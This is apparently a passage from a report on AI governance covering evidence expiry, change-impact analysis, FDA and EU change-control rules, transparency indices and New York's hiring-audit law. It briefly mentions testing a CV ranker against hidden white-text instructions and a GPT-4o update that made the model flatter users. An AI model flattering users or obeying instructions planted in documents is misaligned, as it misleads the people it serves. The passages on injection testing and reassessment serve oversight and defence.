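Evidence about AI cyber capabilities can become outdated in the six months between two Model Reports. AISI tracks these capabilities by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over six months, task length would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate (2^(6/8)) and 2.4-fold at the second (2^(6/4.7)).

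Banks have long reviewed their models on a schedule. US guidance from 2011 called for a review of each model at least once a year, to check that it was working as intended and that the earlier validation was still sufficient. A year is reasonable for a credit-scoring model, since borrowers often take months or years to default. The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a bank can't use it to set a review date for a customer chatbot. Yet the chatbot's supplier may replace the underlying model several times within a year.

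### Combining dates and events

If a change occurs at a random time and nobody notices, the next review will come half a review interval later on average. If the system ranks 20,000 applicants a year, annual reviews would leave about 10,000 rankings based on outdated evidence, and quarterly reviews about 2,500. However, frequent reviews cost more, and reviewers who find nothing four times a year may start copying the previous report.

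An event-based trigger can prompt a reassessment within a day and show what to reassess. Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, risk models that can represent an attack as linked steps, each with a probability. Assessors can update the relevant probabilities after new benchmark results, red-team exercises or incidents. AISI's December results, for example, would raise the estimated chance that an attacker gets through a hardened network, but not the estimated damage once the attacker is inside.

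But somebody has to notice the event and connect it with the right estimate. Anthropic's January incident shows how long that can take. Jackson and colleagues argue, drawing partly on their workshop, that progress in risk modelling depends on institutions that can maintain and update the models over time. They treat validating risk models and tracking their assumptions as open questions. This supports fixed expiry dates as well, because someone has to review the estimates that no recent event has called into question.

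A company can give each evidence record an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it, and act on whichever comes first. The Code uses the same rule for the framework assessment. The scheduled review can also check whether the event triggers still work. For example, a reviewer might feed the monitor a known failure to see whether it raises an alarm, or check whether the supplier's notices are going to someone who has left the company.

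The company also has to decide in advance what happens on the expiry date. When the gym chatbot's one-year approval runs out, the claim behind it would presumably become Unresolved, which Srivastava doesn't allow companies to treat as safe. The manager can renew the approval after new tests, restrict the chatbot or switch it off. If the nutritionist is ill, extending the approval by a month may be reasonable, as long as the manager records the extension as a decision, with the reason and a new date.

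## Deciding how much of an assessment must be redone

A reassessment trigger means a company must check its evidence, but it doesn't specify how much of that evidence to replace. Repeating every test after a small edit can waste weeks, but choosing tests from memory leaves gaps. Change-impact analysis is a procedure for finding which results a change has affected and deciding what to do about each one.

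### From the change to the approval

Suppose the ranking company replaces the component that extracts text from CVs. The analysis has four steps.

1. Describe the change. "We updated the CV reader" is too vague. A usable description says that version 5 replaced version 4 on 3 March and can now read two-column layouts. Someone also compares the hashes of the model, prompt and filters to confirm that nothing else changed.
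2. Find the evidence that depends on the changed part. The agreement scores do, because the testers put every CV through the reader. So does the test for hidden instructions, since the reader decides whether white text reaches the model. The review of staff access doesn't.
3. Choose what to do with each result. If both versions extract identical text from 380 of 400 test CVs, the company only has to rank the other 20 again. It should repeat the whole test for hidden instructions. If the old report states that the reader discards invisible text and the new reader keeps it, the company has to withdraw that result.
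4. Renew or restrict the approval. The approver might accept the new reader, go back to version 4, or have recruiters check every two-column CV until the retest is complete.

The shortcut in the third step works because the reader passes text to the model, and anyone can compare two texts. It does not work for a new language model, because that model's output is the ranking itself.

A restriction also changes the system. If recruiters now have to check some CVs, someone needs to find out whether they do and whether they catch the mistakes. Srivastava treats every such intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Under the same proposal, a renewed approval can't outlast the earliest expiry date among the results it relies on.

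The company should keep a record even when it decides not to repeat any of the assessment. Bradley's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* recommends noting what changed, why it seemed harmless and who made that judgement.

### Srivastava's evidence-validity table

The third step leaves much to judgement, and Srivastava proposes default answers. Each evidence record lists the components it depends on and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone labels the change a patch, a minor change or a major change. The table then gives the default answer.

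| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means the company only records the change. In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't support new decisions or justify giving the system more authority. Invalid evidence no longer supports its claim, so the claim goes back to Unresolved.

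Srivastava applies the table to a major update of the refund agent's language model.

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts at over-limit refunds | Critical | Invalid |
| Forced attempts to see another customer's data | Relevant | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | Review |
| Drill measuring how quickly staff detect a wrong refund | None | No effect |

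The claim that the authorisation service stops over-limit refunds becomes Unresolved, so the company can no longer rely on the service to justify the pilot, and the approver has to review the pilot again. In this example any new model version ends the approval anyway, so the table saves some testing, but the approver still has to make a new decision. The easiest course is to keep the old model running while the independent reviewer repeats the 60 attempts with the new one. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, the agent can go back to recommending refunds without paying them.

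"Invalid" may be too harsh here. The claim is that the service rejects over-limit refunds *whatever the model writes*. If that is true, a new model shouldn't matter, and the company could call the dependency peripheral, which would change the result from "invalid" to "review". But a new model might send requests in a format that the service misreads. Both arguments are reasonable, and the table doesn't settle which is right. This choice determines whether the company runs 60 new trials or has someone take a quick look. People who want to release an update have a reason to prefer "peripheral", so it is better to choose the label when filing the evidence, before there is an update to release.

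Srivastava gives no test for telling a minor change from a major one, so the size of a change is also open to argument. A supplier's version number isn't much help either, since the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users kept the model's name. Bradley would measure how much behaviour has changed against the original acceptance criteria, rather than how much code or data has changed. This requires an initial test to decide which other tests to run, but it can be small. The company could keep 200 past conversations, rerun them automatically after every change and treat the change as major if more than a few outcomes differ.

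Srivastava calls the table a set of illustrative defaults and acknowledges that nobody has validated it. The dependencies in the refund example are also assumptions, chosen to reproduce a result published in an earlier specification. The example therefore shows that the rules give definite answers, but not that the answers are right. A company could check whether they are by rerunning every test after a series of real updates and counting how often a result marked "no effect" had in fact changed. This would be laborious, but a few updates would be enough to learn something useful.

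### Dependencies that nobody declared

The scheme covers only declared dependencies. If a record lists none, any change bigger than a patch requires a retest, which is a sensible precaution. A record that lists three of its four dependencies is more dangerous because it looks complete, and the scheme labels a change to the fourth "no effect".

The refund example may contain such a gap. Srivastava lists the model, the authorisation service and the prompt as dependencies of the over-limit test, but not the payment system. On day 12 of the imagined pilot, the authorisation service was overloaded, and the payment system treated its lack of response as approval. If an update had introduced that behaviour, the test result would still have counted as valid under the table.

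Each record in Srivastava's scheme also lists the exact configuration at the time of the test. For each item on that list, a reviewer can ask for either a declared dependency or a reason why there isn't one. This won't reveal a component that is missing from both the configuration list and the declared dependencies. Switching off or altering components to see which results change may reveal some of those.

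Aviation starts from the opposite assumption. Engineers use software tools to develop and check the programs that run on aircraft, for example to confirm that tests have exercised every line of code. A faulty tool could let an error through, so a tool that replaces human checks has to be qualified for its job under a standard called DO-330. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

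- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the qualification carries over.
- If only the environment has changed, the qualification carries over if the company shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the company has to requalify it, but an impact analysis determines which parts of the earlier work remain valid.

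Reassessment depends on whether the change affects how the tool's output supports the certification, so a tiny edit can require new work and a large one may not.

In the second case, the qualification lapses unless the company can justify keeping it. Under Srivastava's rules, by contrast, evidence stands until a declared dependency changes. A forgotten dependency therefore does less harm in aviation, but engineers have to write an argument every time they move a tool to a new environment. An AI company could reasonably use the aviation rule for claims where a mistake would be severe or irreversible, and Srivastava's table for the rest.

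DO-330's approach also suits the automatic graders and monitors that companies use to test AI. If the gym chatbot firm replaces the model that grades the chatbot's test answers, the next score may not be comparable with the last one, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The firm can check that both graders agree on the same answers before it relies on the new one.

The approach transfers less well to the AI system itself. Zietsman, who promotes a framework for AI governance documents, calls the comparison with aviation an analogy and notes that aviation experts accept that their methods fail for AI. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which outputs a changed function could affect, but nobody can do this reliably for a retrained language model. An impact analysis can therefore spare a company many tests of the components around a model, but few tests of the model's behaviour.

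### Small changes that add up

Srivastava's table covers each change separately and doesn't account for how patches accumulate, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own cumulative limit. Suppose the ranking company approves any update that lowers agreement with recruiters by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates in a row could each pass and together lower agreement by ten points.

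| Version | Agreement with recruiters | Loss since previous version | Loss since assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 91% | | |
| Update 1 | 90% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 3 | 88% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 87% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Update 10 | 81% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every update passes, but the tenth agrees with the recruiters ten percentage points less often than the version the approver accepted. For a warehouse with 20,000 applicants a year, that means about 2,000 more disagreements.

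The company might not detect the individual losses. If it tests each version on a fresh sample of 500 applications, the standard error of the difference between 91% and 90% is about 1.9 points, so sampling variation could easily mask a one-point fall. The difference between 91% and 81% is more than four standard errors and very hard to miss, but a company that compares each version only with the previous one never makes that comparison.

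A fixed baseline solves this part of the problem. The company compares every version with the assessed one, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose for notices to users. With a limit of three points, the fourth update fails. The baseline should change only after a new full assessment in which the approver knowingly accepts the new level. If it changes after every approved update, the company is again comparing each version only with the previous one.

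Even with a fixed baseline, gains on long CVs can hide losses on short ones unless the company tracks them separately. If engineers keep choosing whichever prompt scores best on the same 500 applications, the score will rise even when the software hasn't improved on other applications. The company should therefore keep some applications out of prompt selection and replace part of the test set from time to time.

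A cumulative limit counts changes instead of measuring their effects. The ranking company could decide that five patches to the same component since its last test equal one minor change. Each patch to a critical component would normally need only a review, but the fifth would require a retest. The number five is arbitrary, and five harmless patches would cause unnecessary work. But counting prompts a look at behaviour that no existing test measures, which a baseline can't do, so the two methods work well together.

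### Change control plans

A company that knows what it will change can write a change control plan and have it approved in advance. The plan states which changes the company may make without new approval and how it will test each one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives detailed guidance on such plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance applies to devices that use AI and recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance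 also explains when a change still needs a new application.

The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general shows roughly how specific a predetermined change control plan has to be. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* says a plan should include only a few changes that the manufacturer can verify. The plan also becomes part of the device's authorisation. The FDA's slides on the draft call for acceptance criteria that the manufacturer defines in advance. For plans with several changes, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) describes a table that links each change to the tests that apply to it.

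RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a retraining that falls inside a plan. A hospital uses an AI system to predict sepsis and begins to record two more blood measurements, procalcitonin and IL-6. The manufacturer has already shown that these work as inputs. The hospital may therefore retrain its local copy, provided it follows the manufacturer's protocol, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. With invented limits, the plan might look like this:

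| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retraining on the hospital's own patients, with procalcitonin and IL-6 as extra inputs |
| Limits | Adults on general wards; same purpose and same kind of alert |
| Test | 5,000 hospital stays that the training didn't use, at least 200 of them with sepsis |
| Acceptance criteria | Catches at least 75% of sepsis cases; false alarms for at most 15% of other patients; no age group more than 5 points worse than with the approved version |
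| Impact | Alerts may come late if the laboratory is slow, so the test includes stays with missing blood results |
| If the test fails | The approved version stays in use |

Suppose the retrained model catches 79% of cases, gives false alarms for 12% of other patients and loses 2 points in its worst age group. It meets every criterion, so the hospital can start using it without another application.

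Now suppose the hospital adds patients from the children's ward to the training data and wants to use the model there too. This retraining falls outside the plan, which covers only adults, even if the model catches 84% of sepsis cases. The criteria don't include a standard for how well the model should work for children. Extending the device to children would probably require a new application.

A third version might use only adult patients but do 7 points worse for those over 75. The plan allows this kind of change, but this version fails a criterion, so the approved version stays in use.

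A narrower use can also fall outside a plan. RAPS gives the example of a system that reads the results of qPCR tests, which detect genetic material, from plants, animals and people. A second company trains it further on tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. RAPS counts this as a significant change, even though the new use lies within the old one and the system may have become better at it. The reason is that a claim to read one particular test well requires higher performance than a general claim does. The second company therefore takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

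Plans can also make it too easy to skip investigating a problem. If the sepsis alerts get worse and the hospital retrains the model as the plan permits, the score may recover without anyone finding out why it fell. Bradley recommends at least a documented impact assessment whenever falling performance prompts retraining, because the fall suggests that conditions have changed in a way the original validation didn't anticipate.

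It is hard to say how much work these plans save, because the FDA's summary of its guidance doesn't state how many devices have one, how many updates manufacturers have released under them or how often an update failed its criteria. Other regulators may adopt these plans too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess and monitor devices that use generative AI. A plan for a medical chatbot would be harder to write than one for a sepsis score, because its acceptance criteria would have to cover free-text answers to almost any question.

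### Pre-determined changes in the EU

The EU's nearest equivalent is Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. As CERRE explains, a change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical file. The change must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. "The software will learn from new applications" would be a poor description because it contains no limit that a later version could exceed.

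In the American system, the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. A notified body would do something similar for many regulated products in the EU. But providers of recruitment software assess themselves, so a provider could set itself generous limits and retrain its software for years before an authority saw those limits. This makes the EU rule cheaper for providers to use but considerably weaker as a check.

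If a change goes beyond the plan and counts as a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider may not have to redo everything. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The provider has to reach a new conclusion about the whole system but can support it partly with old results. It then has to know which results the change didn't affect, and a provider that hasn't recorded what each result depends on may find it quicker to repeat all the tests. The Blue Guide also covers products in general, and the unaffected aspects of an AI system are harder to identify than those of a machine with a new motor.

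### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Developers of general-purpose models often release variants, such as a smaller, cheaper version of a large model. The European Commission's Code of Practice lets a signatory do less work on a variant if it can show that the variant is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, with its Model Report in the AI Office's hands, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer needs to know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for a particular systemic risk under three conditions:

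- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that is likely to raise the risk materially.

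The developer also has to allow a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Suppose a smaller model scores 34% on a biology benchmark where the reference model scored 41%, but 45% on a hacking benchmark where the reference model scored 43%. If its general scores are also lower, the developer could use the route for biological risks. For cyberattacks, the developer would have to argue that the two-point increase is immaterial or carry out the normal assessment.

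If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't need independent evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. The developer may also not have to publish a summary of its Model Report, but it still has to write the report and justify the comparison in it.

The route seems to avoid the problem of the ten small updates. A reference model released since the Code must have been through the full process, so a model that skipped part of it presumably can't be a reference. If the AI Office reads the rule this way, a developer can't build a chain in which each model is compared only with the one before. Models from before the Code are weaker references because they can qualify without having had such an assessment.

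The third condition is the easiest for a developer to satisfy without learning much, because it covers only *known* differences. Ability benchmarks are weak evidence of what a model tends to do. A smaller model may be worse at both biology and refusing dangerous requests, but a developer that hasn't tested its refusals won't know they are worse. Anthropic's two trained versions of Claude Mythos 5 had different alignment results, which the benchmarks in the second condition might not have revealed. Testing refusals and a few other tendencies on both models would take little work compared with a full assessment, and the AI Office could reasonably expect it.

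Signatories needn't repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", even without a reference model. The Code gives no procedure for identifying these parts, so a developer needs its own form of impact analysis.

### When an update upsets someone else's system

An impact analysis normally covers the evidence for the system that changed. CERRE's hospital example, in which a permitted update to one system weakens another, shows why that may not be enough. System A scores patients' risk before an operation, and system C monitors them on the ward afterwards. The full example adds two systems from other vendors. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, more cautiously for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates of which patients are getting worse. C waits longer before alerting nurses about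 low-risk patients, to spare them needless alarms.

A's vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. Suppose that A used to put a 78-year-old woman's risk at 11%, and that B and C treat anything above 10% as high. The new version says 8%, which is closer to the truth. B becomes less cautious with her anaesthetic, and C now waits for a heart rate of 130 instead of 115 before it raises the alarm. (These figures are invented.)

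C's vendor set those limits using A's old scores, which wrongly put some elderly patients with a true risk of 8% in the high-risk group. C monitored them closely as a result, so in effect it relied on A's mistakes. When the woman's heart rate reaches 120 after her operation, no alarm sounds, and D may suggest giving her bed to someone else. A's update passed all its tests, and nobody has changed the other three systems.

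Srivastava's table could catch part of this. If the evidence for B and C lists A's score as a critical dependency, even a minor change to A requires retesting both. D is harder to catch because it depends on A only through C. Its record might list C but not A, and C's software hasn't changed, so someone would have to treat the change in C's *output* as a change and follow it to the next system.

The vendors are badly placed to do this because they may not know what the hospital has connected to their products. The impact assessment in an American change control plan doesn't obviously help either. Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) says the assessment should cover how one planned change may affect another, but both changes are to the same device.

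The hospital can see all four systems, so it is well placed to run the test. It could run the records of 2,000 past patients through both versions of A and pass each set of scores to the other systems. If 70 patients move from high risk to low, doctors can check whether C would still have raised the alarm in time for those who got worse. Until they finish, the hospital could show doctors the new version's scores and keep sending the old version's scores to B and C, if A's vendor is willing to run both versions.

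CERRE doesn't settle who is responsible if nobody runs such a test. It asks for guidance on where the modification lies when several systems interact, and on how to divide responsibility between the systems' providers and whoever connects them. A hospital can already ask its vendors to tell it whenever the meaning of a score changes, even if the change is an improvement.

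## How well documentation and reassessment work in practice

There are good reasons to expect documentation and reassessment to help, but much less evidence that they do. Researchers have mostly measured how much AI companies publish, because outsiders can see that. The documentation duty they have studied most closely, in a New York City law on hiring software, has worked badly.

### How much developers publish

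*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their flagship models, from the sources of training data to the effects of use. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high test result came from memorized answers.

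The fall in the average is hard to interpret. The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025, added companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six that didn't send a report. Much of the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023, happened because companies began sending in reports in 2024 and disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

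The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
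| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The usual criticism is that such indices score disclosure rather than safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Some indicators also have little to do with any product, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

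The criticism fits the transparency index well, although Wan and colleagues set out to measure only transparency. It fits the safety index less well, because that index has nine indicators on current harms, including test results and reported incidents. Companies' grades for current harms don't always match their documentation. Meta has published a safety framework and got a D-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published one and each got a C-.

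Converting the letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.7 between frameworks and current harms. This mildly supports the case for documentation, but with only nine companies, the true correlation could be almost anything above zero, and the same panel gave both sets of grades. A careful company might also write good frameworks and build safer models without the frameworks making the models safer.

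### Checking developers against the rules

Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of whether developers comply with the EU Code or SB 53. Outsiders would struggle to review compliance with the Code because only the AI Office can see whether a Model Report was complete and on time.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. Five mentioned no techniques, but the comparison used public documents. Four of the five were Meta and three Chinese companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Meta and Chinese developers among those that hadn't signed the Code, so they didn't breach it by omitting this information.

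Compliance with SB 53 should be easier to check, because its transparency reports are public. Anyone could compare each model's release date with the date of its report in perhaps a day, though judging whether the reports are accurate would take far longer.

Some well-known lapses occurred before the law applied. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A few cases like these don't show how common late or missing reports are.

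Reviews of companies' compliance with their own policies have a different weakness, which is that a company can change its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach certain danger thresholds. A reviewer who compared each company's conduct only with its current policy could still find full compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a case for also comparing companies with each other, since a practice that one company follows is evidently feasible for the rest.

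### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer may use certain software to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, though perhaps not with other discrimination laws.

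For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's AI hiring law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the software is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters give slightly more weight to the interview than to the software can therefore decide that it doesn't have to publish anything.

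For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law would not cover all of it.

The date when the employer first used the software was missing from 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 83%, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. About one audit in six used test data instead of real applications, and at least one of these used scores from a random-number function, so it couldn't show how the software treats people.

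Missing data can change the result completely. Suppose that software selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 54 of 200 Black applicants. The rates are 30% and 27%, so the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.90. Now suppose that another 100 applicants didn't state their race. With a_sel selected out of a_app known applicants in a group, and x applicants of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

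a_sel / (a_app + x) and (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

If all 100 applicants with missing data were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 54/300 = 18% to 154/300 = 51%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.71. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that stated how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios would have been below 0.8.

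The law's annual audit requirement also triggers reassessment, and it seems to have worked poorly too. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they gave no evidence of later changes. Employers or auditors often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a different ratio was due to different software or just different applicants.

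The city did little about this. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, although penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025, which DLA Piper summarises. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They relied on complaints to find violations, but when the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department.

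Job seekers couldn't make up for weak enforcement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so its enforcement may improve.

### What compliance is expected to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would pay €6,000 to €7,000 once to meet the requirements for each high-risk system, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Recurring costs would add €5,000 to €8,000 a year, mainly for staff time spent overseeing the system at the company using it. These figures cover all the requirements, and the Commission didn't give a separate figure for documentation.

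The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5% of that investment.

The main dispute was over the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a company controls its work. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left this cost out of their estimate because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, included it in his. The center calculated that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the study behind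 the Commission's figures, considered this too high.

Either side could be right, depending on the company. A maker of medical devices will already have a quality management system, but a five-person firm that sells ranking software probably won't. The Commission also expected small firms to bear similar costs to large ones for each high-risk system. A provider that spends €14,500 would spend €29 per customer if it had 500 customers, but €2,900 per customer if it had five.

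The estimates may also be too low for software built on someone else's model. If the ranking company had to replace its language model twice a year, and each replacement required a new verification at the Commission's price, the verifications alone would cost €6,000 to €15,000 a year.

Nobody can compare these forecasts with real spending yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) argues that the postponement gave the EU more time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. An evaluation of the Act is due in 2029 (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). By then the rules for regulated products will have applied for about a year, which may be too short to learn much about costs or benefits.

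### Whether records reduce harm

No published study appears to show that keeping a documentation pack or reassessing a system after a change has reduced harm from AI, or to compare similar organisations with and without these practices.

Some evidence supports weaker claims. Asking for records can produce them. Companies disclosed information for the 2024 transparency index that they had never published before. Records can also help people find faults later. State auditors found problems in New York that city officials had missed, and Anthropic discovered its fourth security incident by searching old transcripts. Companies sometimes hold back a model after bad test results, but this is evidence for testing, and nobody has measured how much the written record adds.

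Studying whether better documentation reduces harm would be difficult because a company that keeps better records will record more incidents. If one hospital logs 40 errors by its software and another logs five, the first may just be looking harder. Researchers would need a measure of harm independent of the companies' own records. They could plant the same faults in test copies of several companies' systems and time how long each company takes to notice.

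The EU's staggered dates might also let researchers compare recruitment software launched shortly before 2 December 2027 with software launched shortly after it. However, providers may rush weaker products to market before the deadline, which would make the new rules look more effective than they are.

### The paperwork objection

The main objection to documentation duties is that companies write records to satisfy auditors without changing what they do. Much evidence from New York supports this objection. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit based entirely on test data whose dashboard marked every result green. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

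The usual reply is that even a poor record lets someone check it later and hold the company responsible. New York's law also supports this, because it required employers to state how many applicants had missing data, and without that number nobody could have calculated how misleading the ratios might be. If employers had only had to publish a certificate that their software was "unbiased", outsiders would have had nothing to recalculate. This is a good reason to require records to include counts, versions and dates rather than only a verdict.

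Liability is a less reliable benefit, because the threat of a lawsuit encourages a company to test its software but also to keep the results confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their bias audits. Legal privilege can keep the review's findings out of court. The employer might well fix any problems the lawyers find, but a rejected applicant may never see the findings.

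The objection is strongest where outsiders cannot access the system, gaps in the record have no consequences, and the record does not affect whether people may use the system. The table compares four documentation duties on these points.

| Record | Who can check it | Consequence of a gap | Can it stop a release or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | An auditor hired by the employer; the public sees a summary | Fines in law, with little sign of enforcement | Only if there is no recent audit; a bad result has no effect |
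| SB 53 transparency report | The public, without access to the model | Up to $1 million per violation | It must be out by release, but nobody has to approve it |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office, which can demand access to the model | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | The company can release without waiting for a reply |
| US change control plan for a medical device | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | The manufacturer may need a new application | A version that fails the agreed tests stays out of use |

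Researchers have studied compliance closely only for the first of these, so the idea that the others work better is still a guess. It seems a reasonable one, because New York's law was weak on all three points.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules give little guidance on how an auditor should examine the software or what evidence to collect. Access is also a problem for outside testers of the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so a tester who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations.

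The link to release decisions is often missing as well. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure connecting them to deployment decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The test results could still affect the public release, but staff had already been using the model.
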